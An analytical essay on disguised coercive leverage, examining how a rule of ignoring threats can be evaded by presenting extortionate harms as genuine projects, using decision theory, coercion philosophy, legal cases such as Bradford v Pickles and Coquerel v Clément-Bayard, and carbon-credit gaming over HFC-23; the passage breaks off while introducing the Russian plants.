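# Disguised leverage: applying a rule against coercive harm when the motive is hidden

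## Why ignoring leverage gives threateners a reason to hide it

A threat is an attempt to change what someone does by making a harm depend on it, as in "Pay, or this will happen to you." Decision theorists, strategists and philosophers who write about the long-run future have asked how an agent, which might be a person, a state, an AI system or a whole civilization, should respond to threats. One common answer is that it should ignore them. If an agent gives no weight to harms that others create only to extract concessions from it, nobody gains by creating them, and proponents therefore expect that few will try.

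The answer is vulnerable because it depends on knowing why a harm exists, and the party that made the harm has a strong interest in lying about the reason. Below, the target is the agent who dislikes the harm and whose concessions someone wants. The threatener is the agent that creates or prepares the harm to get those concessions.

### Why threats are hard to believe

The economist Daniel Ellsberg set out the basic structure of a threat in a lecture of 10 March 1959, which the RAND Corporation reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). He treated blackmail and deterrence as the same activity under two names. In his game, the victim chooses whether to comply or resist, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the result or punish. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, and once the victim has refused, it can no longer bring in the concession. So a threat has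 what Ellsberg called "a certain built-in implausibility".

The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she says she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. If Bob refuses, Alice can press the button and have $9,500 left, or not press it and keep $10,000. So if she cares only about money and nobody else is watching, she won't press it, and Bob, seeing this, keeps his $1,000. But if Bob thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she would press it, he does better to pay, because paying costs him $1,000 and refusing puts $10,000 at risk.

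The threatener therefore tries to raise the victim's estimate of the chance that the threat will be carried out. Ellsberg listed four ways to do this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, so that it has no later decision to make. It can put up a forfeit that it would lose by backing down. It can leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or it can appear irrational (or, as Ellsberg said of Hitler, actually be irrational). Because these methods depend on each side's subjective estimates of payoffs and risks, he concluded that successful blackmail is an art and that logic alone cannot settle how to answer it. Irrevocable binding matters most for disguise, because a threatener can bind itself to a harm by building the harmful thing first and discussing payment later.

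### The disregard rule

A leverage harm is one that exists only because the threatener expects the target to concede in order to avoid or stop it. Under the disregard rule, the target gives leverage harm no weight when deciding whether to concede, though it may still hate the harm.

The rule is meant to deter threateners before they prepare any harm. Preparing a harm takes resources, which the threatener recovers only if the target gives in. A threatener that expects the target to refuse therefore does better to leave the target alone.

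*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent called Fiona who faces a blackmailer who predicts whether she will pay. Fiona follows the theory in the title, so she chooses as though she were deciding what her decision procedure does everywhere, including inside other people's predictions of her. If she is the kind of agent that pays, the blackmailer always targets her and she always loses $1,000. If she is the kind that refuses, the blackmailer targets her only by mistake, 0.09% of the time, and her expected loss is $900 (the figures imply a harm of $1 million when it does happen). She therefore refuses, even after she has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly this time.

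The margin in that example is thin. If the blackmailer made the same mistake even slightly more than 0.1% of the time, refusal would cost Fiona more than $1,000 on average, and she would do better as someone who pays. How well the rule performs depends on how reliably threateners expect it to hold.

It also matters that the rule is a policy adopted in advance. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers a blackmailer who has already released a virus by the time the victim has to choose. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they will cause from now on, recommends paying, because refusing will not undo the release. Someone designing the victim beforehand would want it to refuse, since a victim that would pay gives the blackmailer a reason to release the virus. A target that decides afresh each time, when it already faces the harm, will tend to go back to paying.

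A rougher version of the same argument doesn't need exotic prediction. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages others to try, so meeting a $10,000 demand may cost far more than $10,000. Its example of a commitment that works partly because breaking it would be embarrassing is the public American policy of refusing ransom to terrorists. The essay is less sure that commitment generally favours the target, because a threatener can commit too. If both sides could predict each other perfectly, it finds it about as plausible that the threatener would commit to following through and the target would give in as the reverse. So the disregard rule doesn't guarantee protection even when every motive is visible. It works best where targets can make their refusal believable before threateners have invested anything in the threat.

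An agent can also deter blackmail by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an artificial agent that publicly alters its own goals so that giving in to blackmail would set them back severely. Blackmailers would then probably leave it alone. The paper then runs into a problem shared by every version of the rule, because blackmail is hard to define. If two players have to divide $100 and one refuses to settle for less than $80, that seems close to blackmail. But it is not obvious how this differs from a player reasonably asking for $50, or a barista refusing to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. In each case one side withholds something until the other pays. Whether that is a threat or an offer depends on the default point, the situation we compare the act with, and people disagree about what that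 should be.

### What threats could cost

The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that the stakes here go far beyond kidnappings and negotiations in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether a very good long-run future is likely. Much of their optimism depends on moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that each of them thinks improve the world. For example, if most people wanted a pleasant, recognisable utopia and a minority wanted as much total wellbeing as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they hoped for.

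Trade between people with different values leaves each side no worse off by its own standards, but threats can use the same differences to leave one side worse off. In the essay's example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she would put to uses he thinks worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never come along.

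A footnote in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the collected edition of the essays, shows how small a share of resources spent on carrying out threats might ruin the future. Suppose that 1% of all resources goes into carrying out threats, in the worst form available, and the other 99% goes into good things. If goods and bads weigh equally, the future is worth 99 minus 1, or 98 out of a possible 100. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, it is worth 99 minus 100, or -1, which everyone who weighs them that way would consider worse than nothing.

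That calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer no evidence that the share would be 1%, and they say they have not looked into threats in depth. Elsewhere in the same collection, MacAskill gives his own estimate, from draft work, that bads like suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as goods like happiness, well below the factor of 100 used here. At 10 times, using 1% of resources on executed threats would leave the future at 89 out of 100, and it would take about 9% to reduce its value to zero. But a high multiple may not depend on ethics alone, because some bads may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them, in which case a small share of resources could do a lot of harm.

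Extortion can also cause losses when no threat is carried out. Forethought's essay notes that people with the right values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources this way. An agent could adopt a surrogate goal, which is a harmless aim meant to draw threats away from what the agent really cares about, but Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* concedes that this would not prevent the loss of resources. That is a good reason to want something like the disregard rule, which is meant to prevent the payments as well as the harm.

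The law has not solved the problem either. Most legal systems punish threats of violence and have some concept of duress, but the threshold is high. Bob may lawfully tell Alice that unless she gives him money, he will be sad in a way that distresses her. Moorhouse and MacAskill take such gaps as a sign that an objective line may be very difficult to draw. Bob's case is useful because only he knows whether he would have been sad anyway.

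### The plant and the filter

The disregard rule gives no weight to harm that someone creates to extract payment, but full weight to identical harm created for other reasons. A threatener that is open about its motive therefore gets nothing from a target that follows the rule, but it can still collect if it convinces the target that it wanted to do the harm anyway. Disguised leverage is harm created to extract payment but presented as an independent project or a side effect of one. A genuine project is a harmful activity that its owner would continue even if the target were certain never to pay.

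The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic short. An owner is about to build a plant. A clean plant is worth 10 to the owner and does the target no harm. A dirty plant costs the target 50. A filter would remove that harm entirely and cost the owner 1 to fit.

A genuine owner values the dirty plant at 12, perhaps because it produces more, and so builds it whatever the target does. A threatener values it at only 9, less than the clean plant, and would build it only because the target might pay for a filter. The target can see the plant but not how much the owner values it.

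Suppose the price of a filter is 21. The owner receives 21, spends 1 on fitting it, and comes out 20 ahead.

| Outcome | Value to a genuine owner | Value to a threatener | Value to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean plant | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Dirty plant, no filter | 12 | 9 | −50 |
| Dirty plant, target pays 21 for a filter | 32 | 29 | −21 |

Buying the filter makes sense when the owner is genuine, because the target loses 21 instead of 50 and the owner also gains. A target that refused every such deal would lose 29 more each time.

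The threatener's case takes a little more work. Let p be the probability, as the threatener sees it, that the target will pay. If it builds the dirty plant, it ends up with 29 when the target pays and with 9 when the target refuses. Its expected value is

29p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 20p.

If it builds the clean plant, it gets 10 for certain. So it builds the dirty plant when 9 + 20p is greater than 10, that is, when p is greater than 5%.

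If the threatener has to declare itself, p is zero. The dirty plant is then worth 9 to it and the clean one 10, so it builds the clean one, which is the purpose of the disregard rule. But if the threatener believes its cover story will succeed even slightly more than one time in twenty, the dirty plant becomes the better bet, because choosing it gives up only 1 for a chance at a payment of 20.

Near the threshold, a target that nearly always refuses, but not quite always, can bear almost the entire harm for a trivial gain to the threatener. If p is 6%, the threatener expects 10.2 from building dirty, so the scheme is worth 0.2 to it. The target refuses in 94 cases out of 100 and suffers the full 50 each time, and in the other 6 it pays 21. Its expected loss is about 48.

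Disguise also removes the credibility problem that Ellsberg identified. After Bob refuses, Alice has to decide whether to press her button, which would cost her $500. The owner of a dirty plant faces no such decision and has announced no threat for the target to doubt. The plant is already running, and fitting a filter without payment would cost the owner 1, so the owner does nothing and the harm continues.

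Refusing everybody would bring p down to zero and keep threateners out, if they believed the target would do it. But each genuine owner would then go on costing the target 50, when a filter costs 1 to fit. Paying everybody puts p at 100% and gives every threatener a reason to come. To do better than either policy, the target has to tell the two kinds of owner apart at least some of the time.

The designer of such a rule must first define which harms count as leverage, then work out what forms a disguise can take and what an owner's conduct reveals about its motive. Conduct will rarely settle the question, so the designer must also choose how much certainty to require before paying or refusing. The 5% threshold suggests that this standard may have to be demanding. The target may not have to rely on conduct alone when an agent can open its reasoning to inspection or bind itself through programs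 that others can read. For other agents, the target will need rules that don't depend on knowing the motive.

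## Deciding which harms count as leverage

Before a designer can look for evidence of motive, the disregard rule has to specify which facts about the party causing a harm make that harm leverage. Assume for now that the target knows what that party values, what it expects, and what it would have done otherwise. The target could still misclassify harms, because there are at least three ways to define leverage, and they classify some cases differently.

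Under the intention criterion, a harm is leverage if its maker intends it as a way to get paid. Under the no-payment test, a harm is leverage if its maker would not have created it knowing that no payment would follow. Under the known-refuser test, a harm is leverage if the target would do better with everyone certain that it never pays for harms of this kind. If the target would do better with a reputation for paying, the deal is closer to trade.

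### What the act is compared with

Ellsberg's game starts after the threat has been made. To identify extortion, we need to add an earlier move in which the threatener either makes the threat or leaves things as they are (the default). For the threat to be extortion, the victim's surrender must be the threatener's best outcome, since otherwise the threat would have no point, and it must leave the victim worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than both dropping it and the default. It must also be worse for the victim than the default. Ordinary bargaining lacks this last feature, because a haggler who walks away only returns the other side to where it started.

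The plant in the running example, whose figures are all invented, fits most of this. If the default is a clean plant, the threatener does best when the target pays for a filter, which brings the threatener 29. The target ends up at −21 if it pays and −50 if the plant runs unfiltered, both worse than its default of 0. If the plant runs dirty and the target doesn't pay, the threatener gets 9, less than the 10 it would have had from a clean plant.

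However, one condition fails. Once the plant is running, the threatener would rather leave it alone than drop the threat, because fitting a filter without payment would leave it with 8 instead of 9. A designer who looked only at what the owner wants to do now would conclude that there was no threat. The designer can identify the threatener by comparing the owner's payoff from the running plant with its payoff in the default. A threatener gets 9 from the plant against 10 in the default, while a genuine owner gets 12 against 10.

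So whether a proposal counts as a threat depends heavily on the default, meaning what would have happened without it. *Coercive Offers* describes a scheme, proposed by Steiner in 1975, that compares three situations: the recipient accepts the proposal, the recipient declines it, or nobody makes it. For the plant, accepting is worth −21 to the target and declining is worth −50. If the default is a clean plant, worth 0, both options are worse than the default and the proposal is a threat. If the default is the dirty plant, declining leaves the target where it would have been anyway and the proposal is an offer. If the default is a smaller plant worth −30, accepting is better than the default but declining is worse, so the proposal is a mixture, a "throffer". *Coercive Offers* rejects the scheme as a definition, on the ground that a proposal can be an offer even when the recipient would do better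 to decline it. That objection doesn't affect the scheme's use here, because the target is only tempted by deals that it prefers to no deal.

In real disputes the parties often disagree about the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, and that the Soviet Union was recklessly upsetting it. The Soviets thought the default was that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, one could argue that the default had become nuclear war, in which case almost nothing either side demanded would count as extortion.

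Pay disputes work similarly. A union can say that management is breaking a long-standing policy of decent pay, and management can answer that the company is normally profitable and can't stay so at the old wages because the industry is declining. If they agree on a rough framework halfway through the talks, it's unclear whether that becomes the new default. Negotiators exploit this uncertainty. For example, a leader who says he would happily accept the terms but may not be able to control his army is trying to move the default without appearing to threaten anyone.

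### What would happen and what ought to happen

The philosopher Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969) shaped most later work on this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains, Nozick compared a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean what we predict or what we think people owe each other. Kiener calls the first the statistical baseline and the second the moral baseline in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*.

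The two baselines give different answers in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer the one without beatings.

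Relying on the recipient's preferences also causes problems. The philosopher Michael Gorr suggested letting those preferences decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so a company would be coercing them if it cut them off for not paying their bills. Relying on what usually happens can also give the wrong answer. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout, reports an objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than they were, but has only made them a poorer offer.

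The no-payment test uses a factual default, but a different one from Nozick's. Its default is what the maker would do now if it were sure of getting nothing, regardless of what it did last year. Like Frankfurt's merchant, an owner who switches from a clean plant to a dirty one because the dirty one has become worth 12 makes the target worse off than before without using leverage.

A rescue case best illustrates a designer's choice between a factual and a moral default. A stranger standing by a pond tells a parent that he will pull out her drowning child for $1,000. Under the moral default this is a threat, because he ought to do it for nothing. Under the factual default, his holding back is leverage only if he would otherwise have rescued the child for free. If he would have walked on, the child is rescued only if the parent pays, so a parent who refuses on principle loses the child.

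In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), the legal scholar Elhauge makes this point against Nozick. A moral default makes a difference only when it condemns a proposal to do something that would have happened anyway. If the law then forbids the deal, the immoral act goes ahead and both parties are worse off than if they had been free to agree. Elhauge thinks the proper remedy for immoral conduct is a heavier penalty on the conduct itself.

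That seems right for a disregard rule, whose purpose is to stop people from creating harms for profit. Refusing the indifferent stranger doesn't serve that purpose, because he didn't put the child in the water and would have left it there. But the factual default gives strangers a reason to seem callous, or even to become so, and Elhauge's argument doesn't remove this problem. Strangers would have no such reason if the parent were known to hold everyone to the moral default.

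It also means that "leverage" can't be a synonym for "wrong". The slave's beatings are an atrocity, but they are not leverage under the no-payment test, because they would have continued whatever he did. Some boycotts by the American civil rights movement probably were leverage, because the boycotters would rather have used the services they gave up, but their demands were just. A business following the disregard rule would have ignored those boycotts.

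### A test from contract law

Elhauge's own proposal is close to the no-payment test. He wanted to explain why courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreements that one party obtained by threatening to do something lawful. He argues that a threat is coercive when it is "contrived", meaning that the speaker would not have taken the threatened action if they had no way of making threats. A speaker who would have gone ahead anyway is giving an "uncontrived warning", and both sides gain from the chance to agree on something better.

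He states the difference as a ranking. Both kinds of speaker like the new agreement best. Someone giving a warning ranks the threatened action above the existing contract, and someone making a contrived threat ranks it below. The owners of the plant rank their options in the same two ways:

- genuine owner: paid filter (32), dirty plant (12), clean plant (10)
- threatener: paid filter (29), clean plant (10), dirty plant (9)

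Taken literally, his wording would miss some disguised leverage. He imagines a world in which the maker can't communicate a threat. But the owner of a dirty plant may not need to communicate one, because a worried target might offer to buy a filter unprompted. An owner that expected this offer would build the plant even without being able to communicate. The no-payment test identifies this as leverage because it removes the expected payment as well as the message.

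Elhauge's point about when to ask the question applies directly here. He criticises the strategist Thomas Schelling's definition of a warning, which depends on whether the threatener would have found the action worthwhile just before making the threat. By then the threatener may have taken on debts or raised its own costs so that the action is worthwhile. A threatener whose dirty plant is already running would pass Schelling's test, since leaving the plant alone is worth 9 and fitting a free filter is worth 8. The designer therefore has to ask the question about the earlier decision to build the plant.

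Credibility is a poor substitute for any of these tests. The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar argued that courts should enforce agreements obtained by credible threats, since the victim of a credible threat is better off agreeing. Elhauge replies that this is circular whenever credibility depends on reputation, because a reputation for carrying out threats is profitable, and the threats therefore credible, only if courts enforce the agreements. The harm from a running plant is about as credible as a harm can be, but the target can't tell from that why somebody built it.

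### Four owners

The ordinary threatener values a dirty plant at 9 and a clean one at 10, and all three criteria agree in its case. It intends the harm as a way to get paid, and it would have built clean if it had no prospect of payment. A target known to refuse would lose nothing, because the threatener would build clean, while a target known to pay would lose 21.

The genuine owner passes the no-payment test, at 12 against 10. It also passes the known-refuser test, because a target that never paid would lose 50 and one that paid would lose 21. The intention criterion is less clear, because an owner can build a dirty plant for its own profit and still hope that someone will pay for a filter. If any such hope counts as intention, the target will refuse this owner and lose 29 for no benefit. If hope counts only when it decides the owner's choice, the criterion gives the same answer as the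 no-payment test. Formal definitions of intention make the question more precise, but a designer still has to choose between these readings.

An owner that values both plants at 10 is a hard case for all three tests. Any chance of payment will make it choose the dirty plant. If the prospect of payment did decide the choice, the harm is leverage under the intention criterion. The no-payment test is inconclusive, because without payment the owner might have built either plant. The known-refuser test is conclusive only if we know how the owner breaks ties. Suppose it builds the dirty plant with probability q when it expects no payment. A target known to refuse then loses 50q on average, while a target known to pay always faces a dirty plant and loses 21. Refusing is better when q is below 42%. If the owner tosses a coin, the refuser loses 25 on average, slightly more than the payer.

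Suppose the genuine owner has a second site, where a clean plant would again be worth 10 and a dirty one only 9. The owner expects the target to pay for filters, so it builds a dirty plant on each site. Only the second plant is leverage, because the owner would have built the first one anyway but built the second only for the expected payment.

A target that asks whether the *owner* is genuine will miss this, and the known-refuser test can miss it too if the target applies it to both plants together:

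| Known policy of the target | What the owner builds | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never pays | First dirty, second clean | 50 |
| Pays for both | Both dirty | 42 |
| Pays for the first only | First dirty, second clean | 21 |

Paying for both plants costs the target 42, which looks acceptable because refusing both costs 50, but 21 of that goes to a plant that a more selective policy would have prevented. A third plant of the same kind would raise the total to 63, and paying for all three would no longer look worthwhile, so an owner that understood this would stop at two. The criterion therefore has to apply to each separable harm, however respectable the rest of the owner's business is.

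Whether a single harm counts as leverage can also depend on the price demanded. Elhauge discusses an illustration from the Restatement of Contracts, an American summary of contract law, in which a supplier has agreed to sell castings for 50 cents each. The price of metal rises, and the supplier refuses to deliver for less than 75 cents, although rivals are selling the same castings for 55 with a delay of several months. Elhauge regards a refusal to deliver below 55 as a plausible warning, but the demand for 75 as a contrived threat, because a smaller increase would have been enough.

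By that reasoning, a genuine owner that needs only 1 to cover a filter is applying pressure when it insists on 21. The no-payment test doesn't settle this because it classifies the plant, not the price. A target may well want to haggle, but if it treats the extra 20 as leverage and refuses, it gives up a deal that would have saved it 29.

### The lender who repossesses a house

"Pay your mortgage or we will take your house" has the form of a threat, but a usable criterion must not count it as leverage, because a person who ignored every sentence of that form would soon lose their home.

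The usual explanation is that the lender is only acting in its own interest, since selling the house recovers the money it lent. If the lender were certain that the borrower would never pay another instalment, it would repossess even sooner. The harm doesn't depend on any hope that the borrower will give in, so repossession passes the no-payment test.

But repossession passes only if we ask the question after the borrower has stopped paying. At the time of the loan, a lender that was sure it would never be repaid wouldn't have lent anything, so there would have been nothing to repossess. The harm therefore seems to exist only because the lender expected payment. This differs from the plant because the borrower received something when the arrangement began. Without the loan he would have avoided repossession, but he also wouldn't have had the house. The known-refuser test handles this easily,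 because someone known never to repay gets no mortgage, and most borrowers would count that as a loss.

In a harder case, the house is worth less than the cost of seizing it, but the lender seizes it anyway so that its other borrowers keep paying. By Elhauge's reasoning about reputation, the seizure would look contrived, and the no-payment test would give the same result if "no payment" covers the other borrowers as well. But those borrowers accepted the terms in exchange for their loans, and if lenders couldn't enforce the terms, borrowers would probably have to pay higher rates or go without loans. The known-refuser test therefore seems the better guide for penalties that the target agreed to in return for something it wanted. This reasoning doesn't apply to the dirty plant, because the people near it didn't agree to anything.

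### Choosing a criterion and noticing a mistake

The no-payment test is the easiest of the three to apply to a single harm. We need to know only how much the harmful project is worth to the maker without payment and how much the harmless alternative is worth to it, and costs and market prices may give some idea of both. The intention criterion depends on the maker's reasons, and some makers have no single set of them. Elhauge notes that a government may have no collective purpose, although we can still ask what it would have done. But he accepts that the lack of any other reason for an action is strong evidence that it would not otherwise have happened.

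The no-payment test can fail when nobody chooses the harm for the sake of money but only those who profit from it stay in business. For example, photographers might take street pictures and charge adulterous couples to suppress the ones that show them. None of them looks for couples, but those who happen to work where affairs are common earn a living, and the others find different jobs. Each photographer who remains would have taken the same pictures even if sure of receiving nothing, at least until they needed money for rent, so each passes the test. The known-refuser test is more useful here, because couples who never paid would eventually encounter fewer photographers.

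That test requires predicting how everybody will respond to a reputation, which is hard in a single case. It also treats too high a price as a sign of a bad motive. If a genuine owner demands 60 for a filter, the target does better to refuse and lose 50, so the test labels the plant as leverage. Refusing is correct, but a target that believed the label would stop negotiating with someone who might have settled for 21.

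A designer can sometimes check a verdict on whether a threatened harm is leverage by seeing whether the threatener still inflicts it once it can no longer win compliance. In 2012 the US Supreme Court stopped the federal government from threatening to withdraw existing funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, from states that refused to expand it. Writing four years later, Elhauge observes that Congress had not tried to abolish the programme, even though Congress had become more conservative. He takes this as a sign that Congress had preferred the old Medicaid to none and that the threat was contrived. This is only supporting evidence, because legislatures leave programmes alone for many reasons.

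With plants, the target can check its criterion by looking at new construction. Existing plants provide little evidence, because a threatener who is refused will keep its plant running, just as a genuine owner would. If the criterion is too broad, dirty plants will keep appearing at the same rate even though nobody has been paid for years, and the target will keep losing 50 to owners who would have fitted a filter for slightly more than 1. If it is too narrow, dirty plants will cluster around the targets that pay, while similar owners elsewhere build clean ones.

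## Ways a coercive harm is made to look innocent

To apply any of the three criteria for leverage, the target needs facts that the owner knows best, such as how much a harmless alternative was worth to the owner. An owner can often pass as genuine by hiding just one of these facts, and disguises differ in which fact they hide.

| Disguise | What it hides | Criterion it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| A useful project with an avoidable harm left in | That a harmless version would have suited the owner better | No-payment test, if the target asks about the whole project |
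| A real project made larger | How much harm the owner would have done unpaid | No-payment and known-refuser tests, if the target asks about the total |
| A delegate who can't negotiate | Who decided to create the harm | Intention criterion and no-payment test, if the target asks about the delegate |
| An agent that has changed its own aims | What it wanted before the change | Intention criterion and no-payment test, if the target asks about present aims |
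| Selection | That payment decides which owners survive | Intention criterion and no-payment test |

The known-refuser test holds up better than the other two because it doesn't depend on what any one owner claims. But a target can have a reputation for treating genuine and disguised owners differently only if it can tell them apart. If it can't, it has to treat them all the same, and the verdict depends on how many owners of each kind there are.

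### A useful project with an avoidable harm left in

In the running example, whose figures are all invented, the threatener's dirty plant is worth 9 to it. If the only alternative were no plant, it would build the dirty one without any payment, so a target that asks whether the plant would exist anyway gets a truthful yes. The threatener hides that a clean plant would have been worth 10 to it. The target should ask whether the filter would be missing anyway, but to answer that it has to estimate the value of a plant that nobody built.

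A dispute over the water supply of Bradford, in the north of England, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a harm is coercive. Edward Pickles owned about 140 acres uphill from the Many Wells springs, which supplied the city. Water seeping under his land fed the springs. In 1892 he began to sink a shaft and drive a tunnel, saying he wanted to drain the rock so that he could work the stone. The digging sometimes discoloured the city's water and reduced the flow, and the city sued to stop him. It alleged that he did not really intend to work the stone and meant to damage the supply until the city bought his land or compensated him in some other way.

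The city had grounds for suspicion. According to *Private Property and Abuse of Rights in Victorian England*, the London Review of Books' review of Michael Taggart's history of the case, Pickles's father had accepted money in the 1860s not to open coal mines that might have cut off the water. The son asked £18,000 for the land or £11,000 for the water rights, and the city refused to pay anything. He then started his shaft six inches outside the zone that the city's waterworks statute protected.

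The trial judge didn't believe the story about the stone. He granted an injunction because he read the statute as forbidding the work, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision. In July 1895 the House of Lords, then the highest court, sided with Pickles without needing to hear his lawyers. Lord Macnaghten was willing to assume that Pickles's real object was to make the city buy him out "at a price satisfactory to himself". He saw no malice in that, since Pickles bore the city no ill will and had something to sell. In any case, the Lords held that motive didn't affect whether an act was lawful, so a landowner was entitled to take the water under his own land even if his motive was bad.

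The Lords assumed Pickles's motive without having to decide it, so their ruling proves little about what he wanted. When the city still wouldn't buy, he finished the excavation and cut off the supply. That somewhat supports his story, because someone who only wanted a payment might have stopped once it was clear that none was coming. But he may have hoped that the city would give in when the springs ran low, or he may just have been angry after three rounds of litigation. The payment to his father is also ambiguous. The family learned from it that the city's water was worth money to them, but the coal may have been real.

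Refusing to pay turned out fairly well for the city. It dug deeper on its own land and recovered enough water for the next half-century, while Pickles left for Canada much poorer. But the Lords' decision gives the target no protection if it is used as a rule for dealing with leverage. Pickles didn't need his story about the stone, because he would have been equally free to drain the water if he had admitted he was doing it for money.

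### Spikes beside an airship hangar

French judges decided a similar case the other way twenty years later. In 1910 Jules Coquerel bought a strip of land at Trosly-Breuil, about 170 metres long and 10 to 12 metres wide. He was on bad terms with the industrialist Adolphe Clément-Bayard, who kept airships in a hangar whose door was some 90 metres from the strip. Coquerel put up two wooden frames facing the door, each about 15 metres long and 10 or 11 metres high, and topped them with iron spikes 2 to 3 metres long. In 1912 a spike damaged an airship.

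*Coquerel c/ Clément-Bayard* (Terré and Lequette, 2007) reproduces the judgment of the appeal court at Amiens with a commentary. The court examined what the frames could be for. They had no walls or roof, so Coquerel could not store anything in them. They covered only 25 to 30 metres of the boundary, with a gap in the middle, so they were no use as a fence. The court concluded that he had built them only to harm his neighbour by making it harder to manoeuvre the airships, especially in strong wind.

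Coquerel said he was speculating. He argued that the frames gave Clément-Bayard a stronger reason to buy the strip, and that owners are entitled to seek the best price for their land. The judges agreed that speculation is lawful, but not when the means are illegitimate and purely malicious. In *Coquerel v. Clément-Bayard* (1915), the Cour de cassation upheld the award of damages and the order to remove the spikes. The wooden frames could stay because nobody had shown that they had done any damage or were bound to do so.

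In his defence, Coquerel came close to admitting leverage, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that he acted only to do harm. As Terré and Lequette point out, the structure was useful to him as a way to raise the price of his land. The courts called it useless because they didn't regard that use as legitimate.

The distinction matters to a target following the disregard rule because refusing to pay deters speculation but not spite. If Coquerel was speculating, he would not have built the frames had he been certain that his neighbour would never buy. If he acted out of spite, he would have built them anyway, so his conduct passes the no-payment test. Spite is plausible because the two men had quarrelled, and Coquerel's own account makes speculation plausible too. The judges could condemn the spikes without deciding which motive he had.

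AHJUCAF's *Nul ne peut abuser de son droit de propriété*, a short summary of the case, describes the resulting test as requiring both an intention to harm and no justification for the act. In practice, judges often infer the intention from the act's uselessness. The German civil code's rule, quoted in the London Review of Books, is even narrower and prohibits exercising a right only if the sole possible purpose of doing so is to cause damage to someone else.

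Such rules catch people who don't bother with a disguise. If Coquerel had put a roof on his frames and stored hay under it, the case against him would have been much weaker, though the airships would have been in the same danger. The threatener's dirty plant would easily escape such a rule, because a court that asks only whether the plant has some use never compares it with a clean one.

### A real project made larger

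An owner with a genuine project can also do more harm than the project needs. Suppose the project is a plant that does 50 units of harm, and the target pays 0.42 for each unit removed, for a total of 21. By running the plant carelessly, at a cost of 1 to itself, the owner can raise the harm to 80. The payment rises to 33.6, so the owner gains 11.6 after subtracting the cost.

As in the case of the owner of two sites, a target that looks only at the total will miss the added harm, because 33.6 is less than the 50 it would lose by never paying. The owner could raise the harm to about 119 units before the payment reached 50. To detect the leverage, the target would have to know how dirty the plant would have been without the payment.

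Something close to this happened in the carbon markets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Factories that make a refrigerant called HCFC-22 produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which counted under the treaty as 11,700 times as powerful a greenhouse gas as carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a factory in a developing country could earn credits by destroying the gas, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Industrialised countries could use the credits towards their targets.

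Burning the gas cost far less than the credits were worth. A campaigning article, River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, put the payment at about $140,000 for each tonne of HFC-23, or about $12 a credit, which was 70 times the cost of incineration. Even if the campaigners' figure was several times too high, a factory could profit by making gas in order to burn it.

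Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used data from the registered projects to show that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it than in periods when they could. Their total output of refrigerant also seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. The campaign group EIA (2010) reported that several plants produced the amount of refrigerant eligible for credits year after year, although their earlier output had been lower or more variable.

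This evidence is unusually good because turning credits on and off comes close to running the no-payment test. But it concerns only the extra gas, not the factories themselves. A plant could have had good commercial reasons for making refrigerant and still have made more waste because the waste earned credits. Schneider concluded cautiously that the claimed reductions "may partly not be real".

The CDM's executive board suspended the crediting method in 2010, after a formal request from campaigners and an investigation by a United Nations panel (Carbon Market Watch, 2011). The European Union and New Zealand later barred the credits from their own trading schemes. By then, many credits had already been issued. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* counts more than 540 million from 19 projects, about a third of all the credits the CDM had issued.

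The same article reports a more favourable conclusion from researchers at RFF, an American institute, who examined 12 of the projects, in China and Mexico, between 2006 and 2013. They thought the plants' uncredited reductions probably nearly matched their undeserved credits, so that on average the projects had little net effect on emissions. That is a good reply to the claim that the scheme was a disaster for the climate. It doesn't show that the plants ignored the incentive, because a buyer can get fair value overall even when some of what it pays for is leverage.

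### The Russian plants

Russian factories provide clearer evidence because the rules changed on a known date. The factories came under Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for industrialised countries that mostly left the host country to approve projects and issue credits. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes three projects at two sites that together received 54 million credits. Both sites made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even more powerful greenhouse gas used in electrical equipment. Some of the SF6 escapes as waste.

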